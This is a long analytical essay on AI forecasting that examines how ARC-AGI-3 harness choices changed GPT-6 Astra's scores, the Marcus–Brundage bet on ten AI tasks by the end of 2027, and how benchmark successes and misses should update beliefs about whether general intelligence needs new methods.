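Replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points under the standard harness and about 70 with OpenAI's settings. Changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model, and TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect. But TNW reports that another earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had outscored Sol with 30.2%, and that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

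Both sides have a good argument. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and sells them with that reasoning preserved, so a test that deletes it does not measure what customers get. ARC Prize argues that a shared interface makes it possible to compare companies consistently, and that a future AGI should solve the games even when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

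By December the same disagreement could reverse the resolution of a forecast. Suppose that in March somebody had given a 20% chance to a score of at least 85% on version 3 by the end of 2026. Faisal's figures give three possible answers:

| What counts | Best score | At least 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Not yet |
| Company's own settings | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Yes |
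| Competition entries, run offline | 72.6% (Tufa Labs) | No |

The forecaster's Brier score would be 0.64 if results under the company's own settings count. Otherwise it would be 0.04, unless a model passes 85% under the standard harness in the last weeks of the year. A forecast from March that did not mention harnesses should probably be scored on the standard one, because ARC Prize had no other official harness for the benchmark then. By that rule, Chollet's "about a year" has not resolved either, because no model has saturated version 3 with the standard harness and his year runs until early 2027. But he treated Astra's result as the event he had been asked about.

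A resolution rule that relies on the public leaderboard also depends on which systems the leaderboard lists. According to an earlier version of the leaderboard page, it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Astra's runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, so neither of its scores would have appeared if ARC Prize had kept that limit.

The other problem is how to score unanswered tasks. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort on version 1, the model answered 29 of 100 tasks and got 89% of those right. Under the leaderboard's rules, missing answers count as wrong, which would make the score about 26%. ARC Prize warned readers not to treat the 89% as a score, since the model may have answered mainly the easier tasks.

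### Why ARC Prize expected people to stay more efficient

Before releasing version 3, ARC Prize hypothesised that AI systems would keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems could finish. Efficiency was central to the benchmark because Chollet equates intelligence with efficient learning. A model that reaches the goal by trying everything has learned less from each attempt than a person who quickly understands the game.

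The early results were consistent with this. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the game as a whole.

Astra's results refuted the hypothesis within six months. With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The baseline was the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize now thinks efficiency is closer to all-or-nothing, because once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

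The comparison counts only actions in the game. A model can reason at length before each move without penalty, and people had neither a written record of every earlier frame nor much reason to count their moves. Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but this doesn't show whether people learn with less computation. The original hypothesis was about actions, however, and it was wrong. ARC Prize gave no date or probability for it, so it cannot be scored as a forecast, but the organisers reported its failure themselves.

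### What solved ARC-AGI

One reading is that scaling was enough. Greenblatt had predicted this in 2024, and after Astra's release a commenter in the thread started by intenex argued that beating each version had taken only a larger model with more computing time. The best competition entries of 2026 give this some support. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard for version 2. Several copies of an openly available language model write and test programs for the hidden rule, and another process revises the results. This is close to what Greenblatt did with GPT-4o, but with a much better model. Frieder attributes the score to many small choices in design and training rather than to any single decisive component.

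That result also counts against a claim that Chollet, Knoop and their colleagues made in January 2026. They thought that AI needed only engineering to reach 85% accuracy on version 2, but that doing so efficiently would require "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, four teams had reached 85% within the competition's limits. If Frieder's account is typical of those teams, engineering was also enough to do it efficiently, at least by the competition's standard.

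However, Greenblatt counted tools, prompting and thousands of attempts per problem as part of "scale". If scale means only larger models trained on more text, the version 1 results are strong evidence that it was not enough, because four years of rapid growth in model size raised the score from 0% to 5%. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that even in March 2026, the latest language models did poorly on version 1 when they could not reason before answering.

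The results of some small models are also hard to explain by scaling alone. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model. It scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2 by repeatedly revising its answer. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.7% on version 2's public leaderboard. Increasing size was therefore not the only way to make progress, although no network this small has come close to 85%.

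Chollet argues that reasoning models were the new method. He and his colleagues consider inventing and scaling step-by-step reasoning as important as the invention of transformers. On this view, o3 did not refute what he had said about language models in 2024, because o3 could adapt to a task while working on it and those models could not. This explanation fits the sudden jump on version 1. But o3 was still built on a language model, and Chollet had not said in 2024 that a language model trained to reason at length would count as a different kind of system. Someone who had bet on his original statement could reasonably have expected to lose.

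Astra's results complicate his explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% using OpenAI's settings, compared with 35.2% under the standard harness. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the difference probably came from how the adapter handled the history of the game. Astra apparently did not need long private deliberation before each move, although it could still learn during the test by writing notes and reading the results of its actions, and earlier training in reasoning may have taught it how.

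Gary Marcus's "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" points to a third explanation, the symbolic world models he had long campaigned for. Marcus accepted that Astra seemed to be a "genuine advance". The user gleem quotes the post in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum thread.

ARC Prize's report does describe such behaviour. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record object positions, the effect of each control and its planned moves. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

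Whether this vindicates Marcus depends on what he had claimed. People had argued about the same point in 2024, when a critic of Greenblatt's result said it was not a success for scale because a language model combined with a program interpreter is a neurosymbolic system, meaning one that joins a neural network to explicit symbols. Greenblatt replied that if any use of Python qualifies, the claim that such systems are necessary is not very interesting. Another reader suggested that the claim would be false if a language model could return the solutions directly when prompted with the problems.

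Astra came close to passing that test on version 3, since it had no code interpreter in either of ARC Prize's two main harnesses. The symbols it used were text it wrote for itself. This supports the view that symbolic models are useful for learning a new game, but gives less support to the view that engineers must build separate machinery for them, which is how many people understood the neurosymbolic programme.

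The evidence for the symbols is also strongest under the standard harness, where Astra did worse and had to rely on visible notes. With OpenAI's settings, much of what Astra carried forward was hidden reasoning that ARC Prize could not read, and it may have used the same notation or something quite different. ARC Prize's report describes what Astra did but not how OpenAI trained it, so the report is not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from scale.

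Chollet and his colleagues are preparing a fourth version for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones. In January they wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. They have not said what score would change their minds, or how long they expect the new benchmark to last. Marcus was more specific about what he expected AI to fail at when he bet on ten tasks with a deadline at the end of 2027.

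## The Marcus–Brundage bet on ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had left OpenAI that October after six years and expected rapid progress. The tasks came from two lists that Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024 as tests of AGI. Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that they left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

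If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

Marcus and Brundage write that four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The levels in the table follow the order of their list. The last column gives an assessment of the evidence up to early December 2026, not a ruling by the judges.

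| | Task | Human level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Probably met |
| 2 | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Looks met |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult | Depends on the judges |
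| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Looks met for turn-based games |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Depends on the judges |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert | Not shown |
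| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient | Does not look met |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient | Does not look met |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient | Depends on the judges |
| 10 | Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form a computer can check | Most proficient | Looks met |

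Tasks 7, 8 and 9 also require "little or no human involvement".

### Why the stakes are not credences

Brundage staked $20,000 to win $2,000, so he could expect to gain only if his chance of winning was above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Taken at face value, the bet implies that he was at least that confident. It implies much less about Marcus's beliefs, because Marcus could expect to gain if Brundage's chance was anything below 91%, whether 1% or 85%. They later added a note saying that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

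Even the 91% is uncertain, because both men promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins. The outcome decides only who chooses where the $22,000 goes. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 90% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning would gain him $200. The break-even probability is still 91%, but these sums are small enough that other motives, such as wanting a public test of his views, could outweigh them.

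A stake also stays the same when the person who made it changes their mind. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one person staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, a bet that breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. That person at one point put the chance at about one in four, then later lowered it to one in eight. The bet still stood, although at one in eight its expected result was a loss of $1,250.

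Marcus's other statements are a better guide to his views. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and grades it as correct, although AI could perhaps do the reading task by then. In August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus doubted this and offered to bet him a million dollars. *2025 in AI predictions* also records Brundage's view that "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" would exist by the end of 2027. None of these statements includes a probability, so they cannot be given a Brier score.

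In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, a fair stake for Brundage against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410. He offered nearly fifty times as much. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.69 if Brundage wins and 0.03 if he loses.

Forecasters have since become more confident about at least one of the tasks. The Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* covers task 10 in almost the same words, but has a 2030 deadline. Its probability rose from 85% in December 2024 to 95.8% in August 2026. The rise is only modest evidence that Brundage's chances have improved, since he needs seven other tasks as well and has two fewer years.

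### Judges instead of scores

A panel that both men agree on will decide the bet. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone they like and can take months. Marcus told a reader that he is not one of them.

The judges have to decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has done it, because companies may ignore tasks with no commercial value. Engineers may adapt a system to each task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

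If nobody has run the experiment needed to settle a task, the judges can estimate how it would have gone. This rule addresses a weakness in Ryan Greenblatt's ARC-AGI forecasts, several of which depended on experiments that nobody was committed to running. But the judges' estimate is itself a kind of forecast, and two sensible panels could disagree about it.

Only task 10 has a clear numerical threshold. The mathematician Daniel Litt discussed his concerns about the original wording with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the challenge. Under the revised version, an AI must convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into computer-readable form without a failure. The proofs may rely only on definitions and theorems that are already in computer-readable libraries, or that can be traced back to them with limited extra reading.

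If an AI succeeds on each paper independently with probability r, it passes all 20 with probability r²⁰. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers has a 36% chance of passing, and an even chance requires a 96.6% success rate. A Manifold question with the original wording instead requires success on 75% of the proofs posted in arXiv's mathematics categories in 2029. A system that just met that standard would have a 0.3% chance of passing a 20-paper test at the same success rate. However, the bet's papers are easier because they are restricted to results already in libraries, so neither test is clearly harder.

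The thresholds for the books and screenplays depend on taste. One reader suggested a blind test, in which judges read unfamiliar works and the AI passes if they group one of its texts with the prize-winners. Another objected that the bet does not mention repeatability, so a single fluke might count. If each of 20 AI books had a 5% chance of fooling the judges in a blind test, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. But human prize-winners do not write a prize-winning book every time either.

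Cotra reduced the same problem in her 2026 forecasts by naming works for comparison. Her harder game-design task required a text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. A named comparison leaves less room for disagreement than "Pulitzer-calibre", although the result still depends on Cotra's opinion alone.

### The evidence on each task

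In early September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He wrote this before most of the year's major mathematical results, and his estimate now looks too low.

The evidence is strongest for task 10. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that this proof and some of the others came with computer-checkable Lean certificates when almost no human had yet understood any of them. In November AI systems produced a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). AI can therefore put research-level arguments into computer-checkable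 form. The bet's test would differ because the judges would choose the papers and allow no failures.

Tasks 1 and 2 were already close to what AI could do when Marcus and Brundage made the bet. Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* shows that forecasters gave both a 99% chance of happening before 2030. The film task is less certain because it includes knowing when to laugh. When a reader asked what would count as a right answer about a deliberately ambiguous film, Marcus replied that a great answer would say it is hard to tell and give considerations on each side.

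For task 4, the best evidence is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's settings. The Pokémon play-throughs are weaker evidence of learning a new game, since people have written about Pokémon at length and even the faster run took about 50 hours. But the task requires only mastering the basics, not finishing the game. The main doubt is whether the ability extends to "almost any new video game", which would include fast three-dimensional games very unlike ARC-AGI-3's turn-based grids.

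Tasks 3 and 5 both require an AI not to make things up, and Marcus still considered fabrication a major weakness of AI in September. A reader suggested in early 2025 that both tasks might become possible with software that checks a model's answer before anyone sees it. This seems especially practical for legal briefs, because a program can look up whether each cited case exists. Whether a brief is "persuasive" or an obituary "engaging" is a matter of opinion. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the biographies and obituaries must match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*. That is a professional standard, although they had presented the task as one for an ordinary adult.

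Task 6 is difficult because "bug-free" is a strict standard. If a model leaves an average of one bug per 10,000 lines and the bugs occur at random, a 10,000-line program has a 37% chance of containing none. For a 90% chance, the model would need to average one bug per 95,000 lines. The result would also depend on how hard the judges looked for bugs and what they asked the model to build. As one reader pointed out, an operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and the same number of lines can do far more in some programming languages than in others.

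Little evidence suggests that AI can do tasks 7 and 8. In September Marcus said that machines still could not write Pulitzer-worthy novels and articles, as the smartest people can. As of August, AI had also not completed Cotra's harder game-design task.

### Whether a famous proof is a Nobel-calibre discovery

AI has solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis and then VP ≠ VNP, and how OpenAI released its own proof of VP ≠ VNP later the same day. VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

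Litt had also changed his mind by then. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had earlier conceded the 2022 milestones bet, wagered against him that AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* within five years. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded with more than three years of the bet left.

The judges could still reject these results for task 9. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the task refers to scientific discoveries. A proof can also settle a famous question without changing how people think about the field. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found that the Unique Games proof introduces a strange new code, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected some once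 mathematicians understood the ideas.

Human involvement is another possible objection. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. "Little or no human involvement" seems a fair description if a person only chooses a famous problem and hands it to a model, but it is less clear if the person also suggests how to attack the problem. VentureBeat also lists a candidate framework for quantising gravity among November's results. Physics is closer to what the Nobel committees reward, but a candidate theory would need much wider acceptance before it counted as a Nobel-level discovery.

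Marcus has also asked whether such results show general ability. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's unreleased model could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only where a computer can check the answers. In the second case, Brundage might win tasks 9 and 10 with a system that is useless for writing obituaries, and the judges would have to decide how much the separate-systems rule allows.

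### How eight of ten makes three tasks decisive

Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks, so he loses if it can do none of tasks 7, 8 and 9. If AI does only one of these three, it must also do all seven of the other tasks. If it does two, it needs at least six of the others, and if it does all three, it needs at least five.

These estimates treat the three tasks as independent and equally likely. If the other seven were certain, each of the three would need a 55% chance to give Brundage a 91% chance of winning, but only a 6% chance to give Metaculus' 17%. If the other seven had a 95% chance each, the three would need about 73% each for Brundage to reach 91%.

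Of the three, AI is much closer to task 9 than to the books and screenplays. Brundage would most plausibly win if the judges accepted the mathematics as Nobel-calibre and AI did all seven tasks outside these three. If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance, the chance of AI doing them all would be only 48%. If a single bug made AI fail task 6, he would also need a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

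The same panel judges all the tasks, so the results are not really independent. The panel's strictness could determine whether the obituaries, the briefs and the mathematics are all accepted or all rejected. Much of the uncertainty about who will win therefore comes from not knowing how the panel will judge.

### What the result would establish

Marcus has already agreed that a Brundage win would be strong evidence of generality, so he could not easily dismiss it afterwards by calling the tasks too easy. A win would not show whether AI can do physical work, which they excluded, or how much AI costs in everyday use, since a task can count even if the computing costs $1 million.

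A Marcus win would be much weaker evidence against general AI than a Brundage win would be for it. Several readers objected that tasks 7 to 9 are beyond almost everyone, so a system could match most people's intelligence and still fail them. Suppose a general AI would have a 60% chance of passing eight tasks, a less general one would have a 3% chance, and our initial credence that AI at the end of 2027 will be general is 30%. A Brundage win would raise that credence to 90%, while a Marcus win would lower it only to 15%. If the difficulty of the three hardest tasks reduced a general AI's chance of passing to 20%, a Marcus win would lower the credence only to 26%.

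People also disagree about what "general" means. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one, each under its own definition. Someone who accepted both dates could expect weakly general AI before the bet's deadline and still expect Marcus to win.

The number of tasks AI can do would be more informative than who wins. Marcus wins whether AI can do two of the tasks or seven, but seven would mean that AI could follow films and novels, learn new games, write sound legal briefs and large bug-free programs, and turn research mathematics into computer-checked proofs.

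## What a miss says about whether general intelligence needs new methods

Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Most benchmark forecasts come with no such agreement, so people argue after a miss about whether it supports the claim that scaling and refining current methods will not produce general intelligence. How much a miss should change someone's confidence in that claim depends on how likely they thought the miss would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

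### Updating on a single threshold

Suppose a person gives the claim a 40% credence. They think AI has a 20% chance of reaching some threshold by its deadline if the claim is true, and a 70% chance if it is false. In 100 imaginary cases, the outcomes would be:

| | Threshold reached | Shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Claim false | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

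The claim is true in 32 of the 50 shortfalls, so a shortfall should raise the person's credence to 64%. It is true in 8 of the 50 successes, so a success should lower it to 16%. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of the two credences is 40%, which must equal the person's credence before the result is known.

Falling short of a very ambitious threshold is almost no evidence about whether new methods are needed. If the chances of success were 2% and 7% instead of 20% and 70%, a success would still lower the credence to 16%, but a shortfall would raise it only to 41%.

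Many of the large misses since 2021 were milestones reached earlier than forecast, such as Minerva's score on MATH. An early result, however surprising, counts against the claim that general intelligence needs new methods only if people who accept the claim had expected slower progress than people who reject it. Hypermind asked its forecasters to predict scores but didn't ask for their views on methods, so their low forecasts don't show whether the two groups differed in this way.

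### Shortfalls with other causes

A system can also fall short for reasons unrelated to the claim. Perhaps no company made a serious attempt, or the harness deleted information that the model needed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something of this kind blocks success, whether or not the claim is true. The chances of success fall from 20% to 14% and from 70% to 49%. A shortfall then raises the credence to

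(0.4 × 0.86) / (0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6 × 0.51) ≈ 53%,

instead of 64%. A success still lowers it to 16%, because it shows that nothing blocked the system.

After the shortfall, there is a 46% chance that something blocked the system, so it is worth investigating. The person's credence should rise to 64% if they learn that nothing did, and return to 40% if something did, because the test then gives no evidence about methods. For example, anyone who took GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games should have reconsidered once OpenAI showed how much the harness had lowered the model's score.

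Successes can mislead in the same way. If there is a 20% chance that leaked answers let a system pass regardless of its abilities, a success lowers the credence only to 24%, while a shortfall still raises it to 64%.

Forecasts about the use of AI can also fall short because adoption is slow. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, put the true figure that September at about 40%. He thought Amodei had misjudged the speed of adoption more than the technology's capability. One commenter added that Amodei had never made clear whether he meant Anthropic's code or everyone's. To the extent that slow adoption explains the shortfall, the miss is not evidence that general intelligence needs new methods.

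### When the deadline is still ahead

After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, the White House official Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz compared this to warning in 1906 of a growing risk of war between the great powers, and hearing in 1911 that the danger had passed because no war had started.

Time passing without success should still change a forecast, by an amount that follows from the forecast itself. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. If it has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2029 is

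(0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 37.5%.

The person has changed their view only about whether the milestone arrived by 2026, not about methods. Their estimated chance of arrival by 2029 has fallen from 50%, but their estimated chance of arrival from 2027 to 2029 has risen from 30%.

An update about methods requires separate forecasts for the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false. Suppose again that the person's credence in the claim is 40%:

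| | By end of 2026 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| If the claim is true | 5% | 20% |
| If the claim is false | 30% | 70% |
| Overall | 20% | 50% |

If 2026 ends without the milestone, their credence in the claim should rise to 47.5%. If they had given the milestone a 20% chance by 2026 in both cases, their credence would stay at 40%. The new figure for 2029 is 37.5% either way. Someone who publishes only the bottom row therefore hasn't said how a year without the milestone would affect their view of whether new methods are needed.

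### Whether failure counts for more than success

Sceptics often argue that failing an easy test is strong evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, while passing is only weak evidence that it has it. Chess is the usual example. A program that cannot learn to play passable chess is clearly missing something, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could do nothing except play chess.

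This asymmetry is consistent with probability theory when a general system would almost certainly pass and many narrow systems would pass too. Suppose a general system has a 98% chance of passing, a narrow one has a 70% chance, and someone is 50% confident that the system being tested is general. If it fails, their confidence should fall to 6%. If it passes, their confidence should rise only to 58%.

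But a failure can justify a large update only if it was unlikely. The overall chance of failure in this example is just 16%, and the possible changes balance when weighted by probability, because a 16% chance of losing 44 percentage points and an 84% chance of gaining 8 both come to about 7 points. If the person had been 90% sure that the system would fail, a failure could not have lowered their confidence from 50% to less than 44%, whatever they believed about general and narrow systems.

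When a benchmark's designers select tasks that current models fail, those models' low scores are expected and give people little reason to change their views. The scores of later models are more informative, because the designers could not choose tasks based on how those models performed.

The asymmetry also concerns one particular system, whereas the claim that general intelligence needs new methods concerns everything that current methods might produce. GPT-4o's score of 5% on the first version of ARC-AGI was strong evidence that GPT-4o lacked an ability that children have. It was much weaker evidence that its successors would lack that ability, and o3 scored 75.7% within the year. A failure is evidence against the methods themselves only if there is also reason to think they would have succeeded by then if they were ever going to.

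Many passes can be strong evidence even when each one is weak. In the example, a pass is 1.4 times as probable from a general system as from a narrow one. Ten independent passes would be about 29 times as probable, enough to raise a 50% credence to 97%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether the tests are independent. In the comments on *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), an essay on why language models will probably not lead to AGI, one reader pointed out that people keep designing benchmarks meant to require a crucial innovation, and that models keep saturating them. Another replied that the benchmarks are too alike, since most give the model one input and check one answer. They suggested having models find and complete jobs on freelance platforms, or enrol at a remote university and try to graduate. A commenter who was working on a paper at METR agreed that this was a big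 limitation of their own work.

### Thane Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis, who does theoretical research on AI agents, published the essay in March 2025 and was about 80% confident in the view it described. Some readers were 60% or 70% confident in it. He expected that training models on tasks with checkable answers would make them reliable at those tasks, but that the skill would not transfer far to others. He thought models would go wrong on long projects once the work became complex in ways their training had not covered.

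He was sceptical about the methods but did not expect benchmark scores to stall. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, when the best score was about 41%. Since he was too optimistic about that benchmark despite his scepticism, FrontierMath scores were a poor test of his view.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who published *AI 2027* the following month, traced his disagreement with Ruthenis to one ability, staying on course through long, open-ended work. Kokotajlo thought models had probably been improving at this and would continue to improve as companies trained them on more varied tasks. Ruthenis expected each increase in the length of work models could handle to require steeply more computing. METR's later time-horizon estimates, which reached about 12 hours in February 2026, fit Kokotajlo's expectation better. But Ruthenis had already objected that METR's tasks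 were much tidier than real work, so he had some reason not to change his mind.

Ruthenis also argued that if language models were going to develop this ability as they grew, GPT-4 should already have shown it. One commenter replied that a model can have abilities nobody has yet found a way to bring out. Long reasoning had seemed hard to produce, for example, until researchers found that training a model on 1,000 worked examples was enough. As with the blocked test, the more likely testers are to be missing an ability, the weaker the evidence that the model lacks it.

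When readers asked what would change his mind, Ruthenis listed six observations:

- language models producing useful hypotheses for his own research
- competent people starting to follow models' advice on business and research, instead of directing the models
- OpenAI's next reasoning model playing games like Pokémon well without training on them
- a model scoring well on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize for each
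- agents writing a huge program for a new problem without human help
- reasoning models' skills spreading to other areas in ways that looked frightening to him

A reader complained that this amounted to waiting until language models were AGI. Ruthenis called the complaint valid. He had mainly wanted to show that evidence could refute his view, and he expected something subtler to convince him first if he was wrong. Another commenter defended the list, arguing that people have repeatedly named tasks that seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess, and then watched narrow programs do them, so the tests that remain are bound to be close to AGI. The commenter accepted that people using such a list may not see AGI coming until the last moment.

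Ruthenis was confident that AI would not pass the Pokémon test by the end of 2025. A reader guessed the probabilities behind this: a 5% chance of success if the bear case was right, and perhaps 80% if it was wrong. With an 80% credence in the bear case, the overall chance of success was 20%. Success would have lowered his credence to 20%, and failure would have raised it to 95%.

AI seems to have fallen short, since in January 2026 Cotra still listed playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old among the things AI had yet to do. But the 80% was probably much too high. The same reader noted that it would be hard to train a model, find a type of game it had not trained on and arrange a demonstration in nine months. If the chance was really 30%, the miss should have raised Ruthenis's credence only to 84%. Claude finished a version of Pokémon the following May, so someone who had moved to 95% would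 have treated a delay of a few months as evidence that the methods were limited.

### The Millennium problems

AI met the fourth item on Ruthenis's list in 2026, if two solutions count as scoring well. In September, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

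This should greatly reduce confidence in the bear case. Ruthenis had written that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold, and he doubted that the methods would scale as far as the Millennium problems. Suppose he would have put the chance of two solutions by the end of 2026 at 2% if the bear case was right and 10% if it was wrong. The two solutions should then lower an 80% credence in the bear case to 44%. In the same discussion, however, he distinguished between proving a precisely stated conjecture and deciding which conjectures are worth proving, and noted that a computer can check only the former. The new proofs are much weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose conjectures.

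Kruer (2026) argues similarly in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that a famous theorem is the best possible task for current AI, because mathematicians have spent decades checking its statement and the proof checker is very hard to cheat. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer says that in processor design, engineers who specify and check the design typically outnumber those who create it by about three to one. Kruer also points out that software companies still employ engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks.

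In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls it a "shell game" to say after each AI success that nobody had doubted it, and then to name a new feat that would be truly convincing. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem.

Both can be right, but about different people. If someone said beforehand that current methods would do best at mathematics, a proof is weak evidence against their view. LeCun, for example, accepts that language models excel at mathematics. If someone expected the methods to fail there, the same proof is strong evidence against their view, and they cannot weaken it by retroactively raising the probability they gave it. Christiano guarded against this by writing down in advance how he would update, but Barnett did not.

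### New methods without a long wait

Some forecasters think that if current methods have not fully automated AI research by 2030–32, people should become much more confident that AI needs a new paradigm, meaning a basic approach as different from today's as language models were from what came before. Companies cannot keep increasing computing power at the present rate, so current methods, if they are sufficient, should have a better chance of succeeding before growth slows than in the years just after. A commenter on *A Bear Case* estimated in 2025 that a leading training system at the end of the decade would need three million chips and cost $300 billion. At the same rate of growth, a system in 2034 would cost $15 trillion.

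Suppose the chance of automated research by the end of 2032 is 75% if current methods are sufficient and 15% if they are not. For someone who initially thought there was a 40% chance that new methods are needed, a miss would raise that to 69%. This increase is substantial, but it would be smaller if a war, a regulation or a chip shortage had ended the growth in computing early.

One reply is that even someone who becomes much more confident that general intelligence needs a new paradigm need not expect a long wait, because cheap computing also makes other approaches easier to try. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes the fullest version of this argument. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went on scaling up. Companies now have the computing power, so they could scale a new design much faster. They also have many proposals they have not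 tried seriously, because the current approach still works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion before progress resumed where it left off.

His estimates from Lindy's Law match the formula t / (t + a) for the chance of another advance within t years, where the last comparable one came a years ago. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within ten years is 10/19, or 53%.

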